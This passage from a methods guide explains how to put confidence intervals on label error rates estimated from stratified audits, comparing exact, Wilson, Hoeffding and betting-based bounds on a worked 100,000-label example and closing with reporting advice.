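A guaranteed margin of half a point would take about 74,000 audits of the 100,000 labels.

Exact binomial limits use the fact that each score is 0 or 1. The upper limit is the highest error rate at which finding so few errors would still have a set probability, such as 2.5%. For no errors in 533 audits, this rate is 0.7%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least as often as stated, but it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, which uses a better normal approximation, usually has close to the stated coverage but doesn't guarantee it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) recommends the exact interval when a guarantee is needed and the Wilson interval otherwise. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that an interval's width also has to be judged against the error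 rate. A margin of half a percentage point is narrow for the low-confidence group but as large as the error rate in the high-confidence group.

Combining exact limits across strata is harder. Philip Stark's lecture notes, *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, compare three methods. All three assume that the owner fixed the quotas in advance and drew a simple random sample from each stratum.

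The simplest method, which Tommy Wright suggested in 1991, calculates a stricter limit for each stratum and adds the limits up, weighted by stratum size. With *S* independent strata, each limit needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/*S*) for all of them to hold together 95% of the time. For a two-sided interval, the owner replaces 0.95 with 0.975 and does this once for the upper limits and once for the lower ones. For the sample with 3, 11 and 38 errors, each limit then has a confidence level of 99.2%, and the upper limits are 1.9%, 7.7% and 28.0%. Their weighted sum is

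0.8 × 1.9% + 0.15 × 7.7% + 0.05 × 28.0% ≈ 4.1%.

The lower limits give 1.0%. This interval is valid but more than twice as wide as the normal one, because it allows for an unlucky sample in all three strata at once.

The other two methods test a total number of errors directly. They consider every way to divide that total among the strata and reject the total only if the audit results are improbable under every division. Wendell and Schmee (1996) use the weighted estimate itself as the test statistic. Stark's method combines p-values from each stratum, so a fast algorithm can find the division with the largest combined p-value.

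The notes give an example of 10,000 items in strata of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000, with samples of 75, 50 and 25 that contain 2, 1 and 0 errors. The weighted estimate is 193 errors. The 95% upper limits are 471 for Wendell and Schmee's method, 716 for Stark's and 1,133 for Wright's. Wendell and Schmee's method gives the lowest limit here but becomes impractical beyond about three strata. In one case with four strata, it ran for a week without finishing, while Stark's took less than a second. Stark's method is conservative, and in a simulation its 95% limit covered the true value in 99.9% of 1,000 samples.

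Wright's method has the advantage that its separate limits for the strata are all valid together, so an owner who needs a guarantee for the high-confidence group as well as for the pool can report both. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* treats the extra width of summed limits as the tradeoff for such local guarantees.

### Wilson-type intervals

The Wilson interval contains every error rate *P* that satisfies

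(p̂ − *P*)² ≤ 1.96² × *P*(1 − *P*)/*n*.

The Wilson interval computes the variance from the rate being tested rather than the estimated rate, so its width is not zero when the sample contains no errors. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the interval to other sampling designs by replacing *n* with an effective sample size.

The choice of effective sample size matters a lot when errors are rare. If the owner calculates it from V̂, the sample with three high-confidence errors appears equivalent to 1,680 simple random audits, and the sample with none to 3,010. The second sample, which missed such errors by chance, then gets a narrower interval, from 1.2% to 2.1%, and the correction achieves almost nothing. Using the 1,750 audits planned from the assumed error rates instead gives that sample an interval from 1.1% to 2.3%, which is safer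 if the assumed rates are roughly right.

Another option is to calculate a Wilson interval in each stratum and combine them. Yan and Su, in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, give a closed formula for a stratified Wilson interval and test it by simulation. A simple alternative follows an idea that Robert Newcombe used for differences between two proportions. If *Uₕ* is the ordinary 95% Wilson upper limit in stratum *h*, the combined upper limit is

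p̂ + √(Σ *Wₕ*²(*Uₕ* − *eₕ*)²).

The lower limit has the same form. The formula squares the terms before adding them because independent samples are unlikely to all err in the same direction by chance. If the audit finds no errors in the high-confidence stratum, the upper limits for the three strata are 0.72%, 6.9% and 26.4%, and the combined upper limit is 2.4%.

The table gives 95% intervals for the two samples, which differ only in the number of errors found in the high-confidence group:

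| Method | 3 high-confidence errors | None |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4% to 2.7% | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| Wilson, effective sample size from V̂ | 1.5% to 2.8% | 1.2% to 2.1% |
| Wilson limits combined by squares | 1.6% to 3.1% | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| Exact limits added | 1.0% to 4.1% | 0.9% to 3.3% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 6.9% | 0% to 6.5% |

For this pool and design, the squared combination of Wilson limits covers the true rate in about 95% of samples. Most of the intervals that miss lie above the true rate, which is usually the less dangerous mistake for an owner deciding whether a dataset is good enough. This coverage isn't guaranteed for other pools, but the method is a sensible default for a fixed audit with a few large strata.

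An owner who only needs to show that the error rate is below some figure can use a one-sided upper limit. Kott and Liu (2009), in *One-sided coverage intervals for a proportion...*, derive such limits for stratified samples with an Edgeworth expansion, which corrects the normal approximation for skewness. The method assumes that the scores in a stratum are independent and have the same average.

### Betting-based bounds

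All the intervals above assume that the owner fixed the sample size in advance. If the owner checks the interval after every audit and stops when it is narrow enough, coverage falls, because the interval is most likely to be narrow when the sample has missed errors.

Betting-based bounds remain valid at every moment, so the owner can stop at any time. To test the hypothesis that a stratum's accuracy is at most η, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that accuracy is higher. Each audit multiplies the money by

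1 + λ(*x* − η),

where *x* is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the audit. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the owner can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

Suppose past audits suggest an error rate of 0.5% in the high-confidence group, and the owner sets the bets to suit that rate. The best bet for testing whether the rate is as high as 1.77% is then λ = 0.73. Each correct label multiplies the gambler's money by 1.013, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.28. After 530 correct labels and 3 errors, the gambler has about 20 units, so the upper limit is 1.77%. The exact one-sided limit for a fixed audit of 533 labels is lower, at 1.45%, because it doesn't allow the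 audit to stop early. Larger bets give a lower limit when there are no errors, but the largest permitted bet loses all the money at the first error.

For several strata, Spertus and colleagues multiply together the gambler's money from each stratum. An overall error rate of 3% in the example pool could mean 3% in every group, or 1.75%, 4% and 20%, or many other combinations. The owner can reject 3% only if the money reaches 20 units for every such combination. In simulated election audits, this method usually required fewer ballots than adding separate limits, but the calculation can be slow. In tests with two strata, dividing the possible combinations into 500 segments instead of 3 cut the average sample from 240 ballots to 55 but raised the computing time from 0.7 to 99 seconds. The simulations covered error-free audits and two-candidate elections, so the saving for a pool with 2% errors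 is unknown.

These bounds also suit audits that adapt as results arrive. Gao and colleagues use betting to construct their intervals, so the intervals stay valid when the audit probabilities depend on earlier results. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies a similar approach to 300 strata, one for each combination of assigned label and camera station. Its rule for choosing the next stratum gives 40% of the weight to stratum size, so every stratum with labels left has some chance of selection. The other 60% is divided between two terms that depend on past results.

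### Merging strata and testing coverage

An owner can also reduce the problem before the audit by merging strata that would yield very few errors. *Falcon* (2026), a system that filters data with language models, merges sparse groups before it uses a normal approximation. If the owner of the example pool merges the high and middle groups, Neyman allocation gives the combined group 829 audits. The expected number of errors found is about nine, and the chance of finding none is below 0.02%. The standard error of the overall estimate rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.37 points, but the interval is easier to trust. The owner should merge strata before seeing the results, because merging afterwards to get a better interval would make that interval invalid.

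*Falcon* also compares many confidence thresholds on the same audit, so it divides the allowed failure probability among them. An owner who tests ten thresholds and wants all ten limits to hold 95% of the time can give each a failure probability of 0.5%.

Liu and colleagues recommend simulations on past labels for choosing quotas. If the expert labels are complete, the same simulations can also test the interval's coverage. The owner replays the planned audit thousands of times, calculates the interval each time and counts how often it contains the known rate. With 2,000 replays, the measured coverage has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The owner should count misses above and below the true rate separately. If coverage is poor, repeating the calculation with the true variance shows whether the problem is the intervals' width or their centre.

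Few owners have complete expert labels for accepted items. With fixed quotas and scores of 0 and 1, though, coverage depends only on the stratum sizes, quotas, error rates and interval method, so the owner can simulate the audit for a range of plausible error rates without past data. A pilot or score-based correction needs a more detailed simulation, because the results also depend on how the scores relate to the errors.

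### Reporting an audit

A short table of counts lets readers recompute the estimate and try other intervals. For the first sample above, it would be:

| Stratum | Accepted labels | Audits | Weight | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80,000 | 533 | 150.1 | 3 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 278 | 54.0 | 11 |
| Low | 5,000 | 189 | 26.5 | 38 |

The owner should also report the judge's version, the confidence boundaries between strata, and how the quotas were chosen. If there was a pilot, readers need separate counts for each round and the rule used to combine them. If labels had individual audit probabilities, the owner should publish those probabilities with the verdicts, because group counts are not enough in that case. Readers also need to know who checked the labels and any evidence about the checkers' mistakes.

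The report should state the interval's method, its confidence level and whether it is one-sided, and the owner should choose all three before the audit. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, always reports both a Hoeffding-type interval and a normal one, because their guarantees differ. For accepted labels with rare errors, the combined Wilson interval and the summed exact limits are a more useful pair. In this example, the owner would report an error rate of 2.05%, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.6% to 3.1% and a guaranteed one of 1.0% to 4.1%.
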